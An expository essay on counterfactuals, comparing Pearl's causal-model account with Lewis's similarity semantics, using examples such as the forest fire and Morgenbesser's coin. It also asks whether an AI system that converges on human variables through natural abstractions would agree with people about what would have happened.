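# Whether sharing a causal model is enough to agree on counterfactuals

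## What it means to share a causal model

A counterfactual is a claim of the form "had A been so, C would have been so", where A, the *antecedent*, is usually false. For example, someone who forgot to set an alarm and missed the train might say, "Had I set the alarm, I would have caught the train." People rely on counterfactuals whenever they assign blame or work out what caused an accident, although nobody can observe what would have happened had the antecedent been true.

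Two accounts of what makes a counterfactual true have shaped most later work. According to the philosopher David Lewis, its truth depends on what happens in the possible worlds most similar to the actual one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses a causal model, which is a description of what affects what and how. To evaluate a counterfactual, one changes a single part of the model, leaves the rest alone and works out the consequences. On Pearl's account, whether two reasoners with the same causal model must agree on counterfactuals depends on what "the same causal model" means. The phrase can mean at least five things, and under some of them the reasoners can disagree. An AI system that has arrived at human causal variables might therefore still disagree with people about what would have happened.

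### The parts of a causal model

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2018), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, introduces the parts of a causal model with a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist may have started. His example has four variables, which are quantities that can take different values. FF is 1 if there is a forest fire, L is 1 if lightning strikes, and MD is 1 if the arsonist drops a match; each is otherwise 0. E covers the outside factors that determine L and MD. E is an *exogenous* variable because its value comes from outside the model. FF, L and MD are *endogenous* because the model's equations determine their values.

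A *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Here arrows run from E to L and MD, and from L and MD to FF. The graph shows that lightning and the match both affect the fire, but not how they combine. A *structural equation* shows this by giving the value of an endogenous variable from its causes. If either lightning or a match is enough to start a fire, the equation is FF = max(L, MD), so FF is 1 if L or MD is 1. If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, the graph is the same but the equation is FF = min(L, MD).

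The *context* is the set of actual values of the exogenous variables in the case at hand. Suppose that in this context lightning struck and the arsonist also dropped a match. To find out whether there would have been a fire without the lightning, one carries out an *intervention*, replacing the equation for L with L = 0 and leaving every other equation alone. The match still drops, so the forest burns if either cause is enough, since FF = max(0, 1) = 1, but not if the fire needs both, since FF = min(0, 1) = 0. "Had there been no lightning, there would have been no fire" is therefore false with max and true with min.

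Whether a counterfactual is true depends on the context as well as the equation. If the equation still uses max but the arsonist stayed at home, the same sentence becomes true. Halpern therefore defines a counterfactual's truth only relative to a model and a context. If the model has no feedback loops, the model and context determine whether the counterfactual is true, because solving the equations in causal order gives exactly one solution.

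Halpern's models contain no probabilities. Most of the literature uses a *structural causal model*, which adds a probability distribution over the exogenous variables to the variables and equations. *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026) defines it this way. For the fire, the distribution would include how often storms and arsonists come.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) has a plain example of each:

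- Seeing: what does a symptom tell us about the disease?
- Doing: if I take an aspirin, will my headache go away?
- Imagining: I took the aspirin and the headache went away, but was it the aspirin that did it?

Answers at the level of doing are *interventional distributions*, the probabilities of outcomes after an intervention, which an ideal randomised experiment would reveal. Counterfactuals belong to the level of imagining because they concern what would have happened under a different action in a case whose outcome is already known.

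*Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) states that information from a higher level answers questions at the levels below it, but in general not the other way round. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) reports that observations alone, however many one collects, never determine every interventional distribution, so one always has to add causal assumptions.

### Five things two reasoners might share

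Imagine a forest ranger and an AI system investigating the same fire. Each item below includes everything above it.

1. **The variables.** Both describe the night in terms of lightning, a match and a fire. The ranger may still believe that the arsonist waits for a storm as cover, and so draw an arrow from lightning to match, while the AI system draws none. For the ranger, no lightning would have meant no match and hence no fire. For the AI system, the match would have dropped regardless.

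2. **The causal graph.** Both now draw the same arrows. One may still think that either cause is enough and the other that a fire needs both, and the max and min equations then give them opposite answers for a night with lightning and a match.

3. **All interventional distributions.** Say that lightning strikes on 10% of nights and an arsonist drops a match on 5%, independently. If somebody could prevent lightning, fires would break out on 5% of nights under max and on none under min. Reasoners who agree on the result of every such experiment cannot disagree about max and min. What they can still disagree about is a single case, since experiments reveal frequencies and different equations can produce the same frequencies. (Models with no randomness at all are an exception that *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* notes: there, the experiments fix the counterfactuals too.)

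4. **The equations, with the distribution over the exogenous variables.** This is a full structural causal model, and *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) describes such a model as containing all the causal information there is, at all three levels. It fixes the probability of any counterfactual given any evidence. It does not supply the evidence. Suppose that both reasoners accept max and the frequencies above, and that the ranger knows only that lightning struck and the forest burned. The ranger still puts the chance of a match at 5%, and so is 95% confident that without lightning there would have been no fire. The AI system has footage of the arsonist dropping the match, and is certain that there would have been one.

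5. **The context as well.** Both know that lightning struck and that the match dropped. If both also treat the antecedent as an intervention, they have nothing left to disagree about, because the equations have one solution.

"Sharing a causal model" can mean sharing any of these five things. An experimenter who shows two volunteers the same diagram gives them the same graph. Two epidemiologists who accept the same trial results share some of the interventional distributions. Whether people who share a model agree on counterfactuals depends on which of the five they share. The ranger and the AI system could flatly contradict each other while sharing the variables and the graph. Their dispute over the match was milder, since looking at the footage would have settled it.

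### Why an AI might arrive at human variables

The expectation that an AI system would come to use human variables is based in large part on the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed. An abstraction here is a summary of a system that drops most of the detail and keeps what helps with prediction. The hypothesis is that some abstractions are natural, meaning that a wide variety of minds, human or artificial, will converge on them.

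In *The Plan*, a yearly account of his research, John Wentworth (2025) explains the idea with the example of a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities, so an observer who starts with even the slightest error soon knows nothing useful about where individual molecules are going. But the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box stay constant, and after a short time they carry all the information that could help anyone predict the gas. This is a fact about gases, so it holds whether the observer is a person, an alien or a superintelligence.

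*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world but explain them with different *latent* variables, which neither can observe directly. In a simple case from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice treats a set of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob models the same numbers with a large and complicated neural network. The theorem requires both latent variables to meet a condition called mediation, which means that once one knows the latent variable, neither part of the world gives any further information about the other. Alice can then be sure that Bob's latent variable determines hers, whatever variable he has chosen, exactly when hers also meets a second condition, redundancy, which means that one can recover it from either part alone. The bias of the die approximately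 meets both conditions. Given the bias, the first 500 rolls don't help predict the next 500, and either batch is enough to estimate the bias.

Anything the two parts of the world have in common must pass through Bob's variable, because the parts are independent given it. Alice's variable is something they have in common, so Bob's variable determines it. Being able to recover Alice's variable from each part is also necessary for her guarantee, because Bob could use either part itself as his latent variable. The result is robust to small errors in the conditions, but it applies only where a variable like Alice's exists, and for many pairs of observables none does.

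Wentworth and Lorell argue that minds converge in practice. They note that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, and infer that babies must already have had most of the concept. They also cite human-interpretable concepts inside neural networks and signs that different networks develop similar internal representations. The evidence for similar representations may be weaker than it looked. According to EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, a team at the Swiss university re-examined what the similarity scores meant in the MIT study behind much of that evidence, and found a more complex picture.

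Critics think minds converge because they are alike, not because of anything in the world. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues this with a game in which a player moves a cursor around a grid of 36 black or white pixels and flips their colours. A player that scores for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half would learn the categories "top half" and "bottom half". An otherwise identical player that scores for a white rim around a black square would learn "rim" and "middle" instead. A player with plenty of memory could store an instruction for every pixel and do without categories. The post concludes that convergence requires similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, and that a hypothesis with all those provisos is close to the trivial one that identical systems think alike.

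A defender replied beneath the post that only the surroundings need to be similar. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts once human abilities had grown enough. The defender held that each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions. Narrow or weak minds use some of them, and a capable mind could avoid them only by using an enormous amount of computation or data. The defender also accepted that the hypothesis would be false if general and capable systems with different goals failed to converge. Another commenter put both players on one board, where each has to learn the other's categories to predict its moves. This seems to me the most useful reply for AI, since a system that works among people has to predict them whatever its goals are.

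A LessWrong post of May 2026, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, keeps the claim that abstractions converge but drops the claim that this convergence reveals the structure of the world. Its analogy is convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both had to swim fast, but that shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which lack one, look quite different. Image classifiers likewise match people in some ways and not others. They agree with people about which ordinary photographs show an apple, but a barely perceptible change to the picture can make a classifier label it a toaster. When researchers trained classifiers to give consistent answers across several resolutions, the changes that fooled them started to make sense to people. For example, a cloud altered to look like a mountain gains a dark outline, and its white becomes snow. Human-like concepts emerged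 from the same kind of data, but only with the right design. One commenter objected that the post separates convergence from the structure of the world too sharply, since wings evolved repeatedly because of the physics of flight.

The dispute makes little practical difference for lightning, matches and fires. An AI system that learns from human writing and photographs shares enough of the human environment that, under either hypothesis, we would expect it to use the same variables as people. It is less certain to share variables that depend on human psychology. A commenter on Wentworth's post suggests that concepts such as love and humour may come naturally to people and much less so to an AI, and many everyday counterfactuals involve such concepts.

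Even if the strong hypothesis is right, it concerns only variables, the least demanding of the five things two reasoners might share. Wentworth acknowledges that his methods might identify which variables belong in a high-level law but reveal little about the relationships between them. The theorem about Alice and Bob doesn't supply those relationships either. It assumes agreement about observations, which is the level of seeing, and derives a translation between latent variables without considering interventions.

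Two people can describe a system with the same variables and still disagree about counterfactuals. For example, two engineers might describe the gas in a container by its temperature, pressure and volume. One believes the container is a rigid tank, in which heating raises the pressure. The other believes it has a freely moving piston, so that heating raises the volume and leaves the pressure unchanged. The first will say that the pressure would have been higher had the gas been hotter, and the second will disagree.

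## Lewis's account: truth at the most similar worlds

The two engineers disagree about how the container works, so comparing their causal models would expose the dispute. But on David Lewis's account, people who agree about everything that happened and how everything works can still disagree about a counterfactual, because they may differ over which possible worlds are most similar to the actual one.

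### Two versions of the truth condition

A possible world is a complete way things could have been, down to the last detail. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker published an account of counterfactuals in terms of such worlds in 1968, and Lewis followed in 1973. Both use a *similarity ordering*, a ranking of worlds by how close they are to the actual one. Here are their conditions for "had A been so, C would have been so", with Lewis's as it appears in Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*:

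- Stalnaker: C is true at the single closest world where A is true.
- Lewis: among the worlds where A is true, some world where C is also true is closer than every world where C is false.

If A is impossible, both accounts make the counterfactual trivially true.

The ordering has to meet three formal requirements. The actual world is closer to itself than any other world is, so if A is true at the actual world, the counterfactual is true exactly when C is also true there. Of any two worlds, either one is closer to the actual world or they tie. And if world u is at least as close as v, and v is at least as close as x, then u is at least as close as x.

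Stalnaker and Lewis treat ties between closest worlds differently. Suppose that the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian, had been compatriots. Stalnaker's account requires a single closest world, in which they share a particular nationality. Lewis allows a world where both are French to tie with one where both are Italian. If they tie, it is false that both would have been French and false that both would have been Italian. Stalnaker later treated the choice between such worlds as arbitrary, which makes both sentences indeterminate. People who rank all the worlds identically can therefore still disagree about a counterfactual if they use different truth conditions.

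Lewis also denied that there must be any closest worlds. Suppose someone shorter than 7 feet had been over 7 feet tall. For any height over 7 feet, there is a lower one, still over 7 feet, that is closer to their real height. The philosopher Alan Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, uses this example against Lewis. If closeness in height makes worlds closer, then had Hájek been over 7 feet tall, he would have been under 7 feet and 1/n inches, for every whole number n. But no height over 7 feet satisfies all of those conditions. Hájek concludes that Lewis should accept that there are always closest worlds, perhaps several of them. The counterfactual is then true if C is true at all the closest worlds where A is true, and this account differs from Stalnaker's only in allowing ties.

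### What the logic leaves open

These rules settle which inferences are valid. For example, "had I struck this match, it would have lit" does not imply "had I struck this match in a room without oxygen, it would have lit". The closest worlds where I strike the match have oxygen in the room, so the first counterfactual can be true even if the match fails to light in worlds without it. This was a success for Lewis's account, because the inference is valid on accounts that evaluate every counterfactual over the same fixed set of possible worlds.

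However, similarity contributes little to the result. Hájek points out that one could rank worlds by size, beauty or smelliness, or even put the most dissimilar worlds first, and still block the inference about the match. The inference is blocked because only the top-ranked worlds count, whatever the ranking measures. Lewis himself calls his truth condition "only a skeleton", which needs a similarity ordering before it implies much about particular counterfactuals.

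A pair of examples from the philosopher W. V. Quine shows how much this leaves open. If Julius Caesar had been in command in the Korean War, would he have used the atom bomb or catapults? Someone who imagines a ruthless Caesar with modern weapons will say the bomb, while someone who imagines him bringing his own knowledge of warfare will say catapults. Both rely on the same facts about Caesar and Korea, and no further historical evidence would show that one of them was wrong.

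According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), Quine thought the speaker's imagination and purpose were what mattered here, and he doubted that such sentences describe the world at all. Lewis concluded, more mildly, that each answer is right in some contexts, but that nobody can properly give both at once, because the context helps determine the similarity ordering. Two historians with identical beliefs could therefore contradict each other, or seem to, until they noticed that they were holding different things fixed.

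### Nixon and the button

In 1975 Kit Fine raised an objection that seemed to refute Lewis's account. "Had Nixon pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true, or can at least be imagined to be true. But suppose that no nuclear holocaust ever actually happens. A world where Nixon presses the button and a fault stops the missiles is then much more like ours than one where the holocaust happens. Lewis's account therefore seems to imply that, had Nixon pressed the button, there would have been no holocaust.

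Lewis replied that the ordering behind counterfactuals differs from the one behind our offhand judgments of similarity. To find the right ordering, he supposed that in the actual world the button works and nobody can stop the attack, and compared several worlds where Nixon presses it. These worlds differ in how well they match the actual course of events and in how many *miracles* they contain, meaning events that break the actual world's laws of nature.

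| World | What happens | Miracles | Match with actual events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holocaust | A few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, he presses the button and the missiles launch | One small | Perfect until just before he presses |
| Fizzle | He presses, but the signal vanishes on its way to the rockets | Two small | Perfect until just before he presses, approximate afterwards |
| Cover-up | He presses, and then the signal and every trace of the deed vanish | One small, one big | Perfect except for a short interval |
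| No miracle | He presses, and the actual laws hold throughout | None | Never perfect, even in the remote past |

The cover-up takes a big miracle because pressing a button leaves many traces, including fingerprints, a click on a tape, a slightly warmer wire, Nixon's memories, and light escaping through the window into space. Removing each kind of trace breaks the laws in a different way and place. The world with no miracle differs from ours throughout its past because Lewis assumes deterministic laws, a choice the section on backtracking returns to.

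If Fine's sentence is to be true, the holocaust world must be the closest of the four. Lewis got this result with a ranked list of priorities:

1. Avoid big, widespread and varied violations of law.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches perfectly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters people care about greatly.

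The cover-up world ranks below the holocaust world on the first priority, and the world with no miracle ranks below it on the second. The fizzle world ties with the holocaust world on both but ranks below it on the third, because it contains an extra small miracle. Its resemblance to our peaceful world counts only under the fourth priority, so it can't change the ranking.

Lewis said openly that he started with counterfactuals people accept and looked for an ordering that would make them true. The philosopher Paul Horwich, whose complaint is recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, asked why people should have evolved so "baroque" a notion. If Lewis is right about the list, someone who knew every fact and every law still couldn't derive the list from them, and would have to learn it from the counterfactuals people accept.

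Philosophers still use Lewis's list. *Backwards counterfactuals* (Rennick and McDonnell, 2025) adapts it to stories about time travel and notes that it does not directly capture how counterfactuals depend on context. Lewis meant the list for what he called the standard way of resolving the vagueness of counterfactuals, so two people who accept it could still disagree about Caesar.

### Morgenbesser's coin

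In an example from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, a friend invites you to bet that a coin will land heads. You decline, and it lands heads. Your friend says, "If you had bet on heads, you would have won," and this seems true. Lewis's list cannot account for this judgment if the toss is truly random.

Suppose you bet and the coin lands heads in one world and tails in another. Each world needs one small miracle to make you accept the bet, and each matches the actual world perfectly until then. After that neither matches perfectly, because you have made a bet that you actually declined. Only the fourth priority, approximate similarity, could separate them. If it has no weight, the two worlds tie, and the most your friend can say is that you might have won. If it has some weight, the heads world is more similar in the result of the toss, but the tails world is more similar in that you won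 nothing. Schaffer (2004), in *Counterfactuals, causal independence and conceptual circularity*, adds that either fact might have the wider ramifications, so one can always add details to the story that favour tails.

Giving more weight to approximate similarity would not fix this, because in other examples it should have no weight. The philosopher Pavel Tichý imagined a man, Jones, who always wears his hat when it rains and wears it at random when it doesn't. Today it is raining and Jones is wearing his hat. It seems false that he would have been wearing it if the weather had been dry, so in this case we should not hold fixed the fact that he is wearing it. Lewis knew of both examples and wrote that he "would like to know why" different cases come out differently.

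A popular explanation is that Jones's hat depends causally on the rain, whereas the coin does not depend on your bet. Schaffer builds this into Lewis's list by counting a match with the actual world only in facts that are causally independent of the antecedent. The blog post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* gives the structural equation for the bet as W = B × H, where B is 1 if you bet, H is 1 if the coin lands heads, and W is 1 if you win. Keeping the actual value of H brings a world closer because H does not depend on B, but keeping the actual value of W does not, because W depends on B. The heads world is therefore closer, and you would have won if you had bet.

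The amendment also handles cases that don't involve chance. In one, a beetle sits in a sealed box with a button wired to a nuclear bomb. It never touches the button, and soon afterwards something erases the box and everything in it. Had the beetle bumped the button, there would surely have been a nuclear holocaust. But a small miracle could have stopped the signal, and since all traces of the bump would have been erased with the box, the world would then have matched ours perfectly. That peaceful world is the closest on Lewis's original list. Its peaceful future does not count toward similarity on Schaffer's list, because whether there is peace depends on whether the beetle bumps the button.

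The logician Frank Veltman proposed an account that uses a non-causal kind of dependence. When we suppose a fact away, we also give up other facts as needed, according to which facts determine which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that this account gives the right answer for the coin but fails for a light that is on only when switches A and B are both up. Suppose that A is up, B is down and the light is off. Had B been up, the light would have been on. But the facts that A is up and the light is off together determine that B is down. Veltman's account therefore lets us give up the fact that A is up when we suppose that B is up, and then the light might have stayed off. The account leaves out the direction of dependence, which the arrows in a causal graph record. The light depends on the switches, and neither switch depends on the light.

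The amendment is a problem for Lewis, who wanted to explain causation in terms of counterfactuals. Loewenstein, in *Morgenbesser's Coin*, says that it rules out any such reduction, while Schaffer thinks the circularity is harmless. But the amendment helps two people who are trying to agree on counterfactuals. If causal structure decides which facts count towards similarity, people who share a causal graph already share part of their similarity ordering. Pearl's account addresses how much of that ordering a causal model can replace.

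Not everyone accepts that you would have won. Loewenstein describes a machine that tosses the coin by firing a photon at two slits, with an irreducibly random 50% chance that it enters either one. She suggests evaluating the counterfactual by going back to just before the bet, making the small change needed for you to place it, and letting events unfold again. The photon could then enter either slit. She grants that most people immediately judge the counterfactual true, but thinks everyday experience misleads them. If a basketball shot has a 99.9% chance of going in, changing something irrelevant will almost never alter the result, so we learn to treat causally irrelevant changes as making no difference. In *Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin*, Goodsell (2022) likewise argues that it is a mistake to infer that an outcome would have been the same just because the change could not have affected it.

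Schaffer has some evidence that the intuition is more than carelessness about chance. If we suppose that the bettor had swatted the coin in mid-air, we readily say only that he might have won. People seem to notice whether the change could have affected the coin. Noordhof holds that they track probabilistic independence, that is, whether the change leaves the chances as they were. But the chance of winning is one half whichever side you bet on, as Schaffer notes, so this view seems to imply that if someone bet on tails and lost, we should hold his loss fixed along with the toss when we suppose that he had bet on heads. Noordhof has a way around this problem, but according to Loewenstein it relies on other controversial commitments of his.

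Schaffer and Loewenstein could draw the same causal graph for the coin and write down the same probabilities. They differ over whether the imagined world keeps the result of the actual toss. A causal model with a probability distribution does not settle this without an added rule for whether to keep the result.

### Hájek's case against "most" and "similar"

Hájek wants to abandon the similarity approach. He objects, among other things, that considering only the most similar worlds leaves out all the others, including some that had a good chance of being actual. If Rome is easier for us to reach than Baghdad, then the most similar worlds where we are in one of the two cities are worlds where we are in Rome, so "if we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy" comes out true. Nearly everyone Hájek has asked calls it false. He gets much the same reaction to a version without "or", which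 supposes that we were in a great ancient city on a river beginning with "Ti" (the Tiber or the Tigris). Although these polls are informal, their results are hard to dispute.

Hájek also objects that similarity often favours the wrong worlds. He did not click his fingers at any point last year. Lewis's second priority favours the longest possible perfect match with the actual past, which implies that if Hájek had clicked them, he would have done so as late as possible, at midnight on New Year's Eve. The same goes for billions of other people who did not click their fingers, so the account also implies that if they had all done so, they would have done it in unison. Similarly, suppose a radioactive atom did not decay last year. Lewis's list implies that if it had, it would have done so in the final second, even though decay was most likely early in the year and least likely in that second.

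The finger-click example is strong evidence against the second priority as Lewis wrote it, but weaker evidence against similarity in general. Hájek notes that Lewis says earlier in the same article that "a lot of" perfect match is worth a small miracle, which does not require maximizing it. A defender could drop the word "maximize" and let all the times of year tie, and Rome and Baghdad as well. Hájek replies that he can take whatever ranking the defender settles on and construct a new antecedent that covers some worlds at the top and some lower down.

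Hájek proposes using chance instead of similarity. On his account, a counterfactual is true if, shortly before the time of the antecedent, the chance of C given A was exactly 1. This handles the examples of the atom and the fingers, but it makes most everyday counterfactuals false. "If I had let go of the cup, it would have fallen" is false, because a freak updraft might have held the cup up or someone might have caught it. Hájek accepts this and says that such sentences are approximately true, in the way that France is approximately hexagonal. The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb also uses chances, but requires only that the chance be very high. So Hájek and Leitgeb could agree about the chance of every possible outcome and still disagree about whether the sentence about the cup is true.

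### An experiment on the logic itself

Most objections to Lewis concern particular orderings, and a defender can always look for a better one. McHugh and Klochowicz (2024), in *New Experimental Evidence Against the Similarity Approach to Conditionals*, tested something that no choice of ordering can change. It is a rule called Reciprocity:

- If A were so, B would be so.
- If B were so, A would be so.
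- If A were so, C would be so.
- Therefore, if B were so, C would be so.

The rule holds on Lewis's account. If there are closest worlds, then B is true at all the closest A-worlds by the first premise, and A is true at all the closest B-worlds by the second. The two sets are therefore the same, so if C is true throughout one, it is true throughout the other. McHugh and Klochowicz also prove the rule without assuming that there are closest worlds or that every pair of worlds is comparable.

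They recruited 80 native English speakers online and gave each of them three scenarios, one about switches, one about sweets and one about playing cards. In the switches scenario, two switches, A and B, can each be up, in the middle or down. A light is on exactly when A is in the middle and B is anywhere but down. At the moment A is in the middle but B is down, so the light is off. A shaded area of the diagram covers the up and middle positions of both switches. Participants had to answer four practice questions about the rules correctly before they could go on to judge these sentences, in random order among others:

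- If switch B were in the shaded area, both switches would be.
- If both switches were in the shaded area, switch B would be.
- If switch B were in the shaded area, the light would be on.
- If both switches were in the shaded area, the light would be on.

The last sentence is the conclusion, and it follows from the others by Reciprocity. Across the three scenarios, participants judged each premise true at least 225 times out of 240. They judged the conclusion true only 163 times, false 43 times and indeterminate 26 times, and were unsure the other 8 times. When participants accepted all three premises, they rejected the conclusion 28% of the time. Two participants were excluded for making too many errors. Of the remaining 78, 39 accepted the premises and rejected the conclusion at least once in a scenario where they also got the control questions right.

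Each scenario included a true control sentence that was just as complicated as the conclusion. For the switches, it was "if both switches were in the middle, the light would be on". Participants accepted the controls 232 times out of 240 across the three scenarios, so confusion is an unlikely explanation. The case also does not depend on the order of events, which defenders of similarity could use to answer earlier counterexamples.

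A more promising reply is that the ordering changed from one sentence to the next. Stalnaker gave this reply to an older example, in which a cat sleeps beside some jewels. An alarm would wake the cat, and the cat would set off the alarm if it woke. "If the alarm had sounded, the cat would have woken up" is true only if we ignore the possibility that the cat set it off. "If the cat had woken up, he would have set off the alarm" is true only if we consider that possibility. No single ordering makes both sentences true, so the example does not count against the rule. Similarly, the words "both switches" may have prompted some participants to imagine moving switch A as well, perhaps to the up position, where the light would be off. This fits the response times, since participants took about 1.9 seconds longer to call the conclusion false than true, and McHugh and Klochowicz suggest that imagining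 switch A elsewhere takes extra effort.

This reply saves the logic by letting the ordering depend on the wording of the antecedent. Schaffer's amendment already has a similar consequence, because the antecedent determines which facts are causally independent of it. But if each antecedent can have its own ordering, we can no longer use Reciprocity to predict which sentences people will accept together, and we need an explanation of how the wording selects the ordering. McHugh has proposed that we vary whatever part of the world the antecedent is about. "Both switches are in the shaded area" might be about both switches, or only about switch B, whose position makes the sentence false, and this would account for the split.

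The participants knew the light's full wiring and each switch's position, so they shared the equations and the context. They still gave different answers to the last question, because "both switches are in the shaded area" does not specify switch A's exact position. Ivano Ciardelli, Linmin Zhang and Lucas Champollion have a rule for such cases that works with structural causal models. Under this rule, switch A stays in the middle because its position is not part of why the antecedent is false, so the light comes on. Most answers agree with the rule, but half of the participants departed from it at least once.

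## Pearl's account, and the argument that a shared model is enough

Lewis's account depends on a ranking of whole possible worlds, and people who know all the same facts can still rank worlds differently. Pearl replaces the ranking with a procedure for constructing the counterfactual world from a causal model and the facts of the case, which seems to leave less room for disagreement.

### Three steps

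Pearl evaluates a counterfactual as follows:

1. Infer the values of the exogenous variables from what actually happened.
2. Intervene to make the antecedent true, by replacing the equation of each variable it mentions.
3. Compute the remaining variables from the remaining equations, using the exogenous values from step 1.

He calls these steps abduction, action and prediction. To see how they work, imagine a gardener growing tomatoes. X is how sunny the season was, Y is how leafy the plants became and Z is the size of the harvest, all measured as differences from a typical year. Sun makes the plants leafier, and both sun and leaves add to the harvest. The exogenous variables U1, U2 and U3 stand for everything else that matters:

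- X = U1
- Y = X + U2
- Z = X + Y + U3

This year X was 1, Y was 2 and Z was 2. How large would the harvest have been had Y been 3?

Working back through the equations gives U1 = 1, U2 = 2 − 1 = 1 and U3 = 2 − 1 − 2 = −1. The negative value of U3 means that something outside the model, perhaps a pest, reduced the harvest. The intervention replaces Y = X + U2 with Y = 3. X is still 1, because its equation and U1 have not changed, so if Y had been 3, Z would have been 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

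Step 1 makes the answer specific to this season. Skipping it and setting U3 to its typical value of 0 would give 1 + 3 + 0 = 4. That is a sensible forecast for another equally sunny year with leafier plants, but it leaves out the pest that ate this year's tomatoes. Step 2 matters because a gardener who kept the equation for Y and asked what would have made the plants leafier might answer "more sun", which could also change the harvest. That would be backtracking, which is discussed in its own section below.

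The three observations here reveal all three exogenous values, but in real cases some of them are often uncertain. A forest ranger who knows only that lightning struck and the forest burned can't tell whether a match dropped. Step 1 then gives a probability for each possible context, so the answer to the counterfactual is also a probability.

Step 1 also settles Morgenbesser's coin, if we treat the toss as exogenous. The coin landed heads, and intervening on your bet doesn't change that, so you would have won if you had bet heads. Pearl's procedure therefore determines whether to keep the result of the toss, which a causal graph with probabilities did not. Loewenstein, who would rerun the toss, has to reject the procedure or deny that the toss is exogenous. Stern (2021) notes in *Interventionist counterfactuals and the nearness of worlds* that theorists have not settled how to extend the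 account to causal relationships that are themselves indeterministic.

The method is used in practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, climate scientists use interventionist counterfactuals to attribute extreme weather to climate change. Vandenburgh's *Causal Models and the Logic of Counterfactuals* gives the example of economists who have used parts of the method to estimate what would have happened if certain countries had not joined the EU.

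### Constructing a world and ranking worlds

Halpern redescribes Pearl's procedure in Lewis's terms by treating each combination of values as a possible world and using the equations, instead of similarity, to determine which world is closest. The forest fire example has eight worlds, since lightning, match and fire are each present or absent. If all three are actually present, the closest world without a match still has lightning, and the equation for the fire determines whether there is also a fire.

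An intervention resembles one of Lewis's small miracles, since it breaks a single local law and leaves everything earlier as it was. But the two accounts can put the break in different places. Suppose a captain signals to ten soldiers and all ten fire. On Pearl's account, the captain would still have signalled if none of them had fired, because one replaces the ten soldiers' equations and leaves the captain's alone. On Lewis's account, a single small miracle in the captain's brain may be a smaller departure from the actual world than ten separate ones, in which case the captain would not have signalled. The philosopher James Woodward described this difference in a passage that Huber (2014) quotes in *Structural Equations and Beyond*. Woodward thinks Lewis's account puts the miracle in the wrong place.

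Huber asked what a ranking of worlds must be like to yield the same counterfactuals as a causal model. Favouring worlds that satisfy the model's equations isn't enough. Take a model with only lightning and fire, in which there is a fire exactly when lightning strikes, and suppose that lightning struck. In this model, there would still have been lightning had there been no fire, because an intervention on the fire leaves the lightning in place. But a world with lightning and no fire violates the equation, while a world with neither satisfies it, so a ranking based only on violations would wrongly put the world with neither first.

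Huber therefore imposes two constraints on how worlds are ranked. The first is that breaking an equation early in a causal chain counts as worse than breaking one later. The second, which is much like Lewis's second priority, is that a match with the actual facts brings a world closer. Rankings that meet both constraints preserve all the counterfactuals of the causal model. Without the second, two people could accept the same equations as the laws of the forest and still disagree about whether there would have been lightning.

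### Galles and Pearl's claim

In 1998 David Galles and Pearl compared the logic of the two accounts. They claimed that acyclic causal models, which have no feedback loops, put no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond Lewis's own, because causal models satisfy all of Lewis's axioms that they considered relevant. Halpern objected that, if anything, this supports the opposite conclusion. A framework that satisfies all of Lewis's axioms may also satisfy others, which would make it more restrictive than his.

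Galles and Pearl had in fact found a further axiom themselves, which they called reversibility. Suppose that Ada, Ben and Cleo were invited to a party and none of them went. Here are three claims about them:

- Had Ada gone, neither Ben nor Cleo would have gone.
- Had Ada and Ben gone, Cleo would have gone.
- Had Ada and Cleo gone, Ben would have gone.

Lewis's logic allows all three claims to be true. They are true if the world where only Ada goes is closest to the actual one, followed by the world where all three people go, and then the rest. No acyclic model allows this, because Ben's and Cleo's choices can't each affect the other. If Ben's choice has no effect on Cleo's, then adding Ben to a party with Ada can't make Cleo go, so the first two claims conflict. If Cleo's choice has no effect on Ben's, the first and last claims conflict for the same reason.

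Pearl told Halpern in 2010 that he had meant to restrict Lewis's account to acyclic cases as well. Nobody had defined an acyclic version of Lewis's account, so Halpern did. In his version, each antecedent has a single closest world, and the variables have a fixed order such that supposing a change to a later variable never changes an earlier one. Halpern then proved that any acyclic causal model, together with a context, yields a ranking that makes the same counterfactuals true, and that any acyclic ranking yields a causal model in the same way. So Galles and Pearl's claim is correct for this subclass of Lewis's structures, although their argument did not establish it.

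The match covers only antecedents that set one or more variables to particular values, such as "had Ada gone and Ben stayed at home". It does not cover antecedents with "or", which a later section takes up. One might expect this restriction to be harmless as long as nobody uses such an antecedent. Halpern showed otherwise with models that do have feedback but still have exactly one solution under every intervention. Let the three friends follow these rules:

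- Ada goes exactly when Cleo goes and Ben doesn't.
- Ben goes exactly when Ada goes and Cleo doesn't.
- Cleo goes exactly when Ben goes and Ada doesn't.

The only solution is that nobody goes. If we intervene to send Ada, Ben goes and Cleo doesn't. If we send Ben, Cleo goes and Ada doesn't. If we send Cleo, Ada goes and Ben doesn't.

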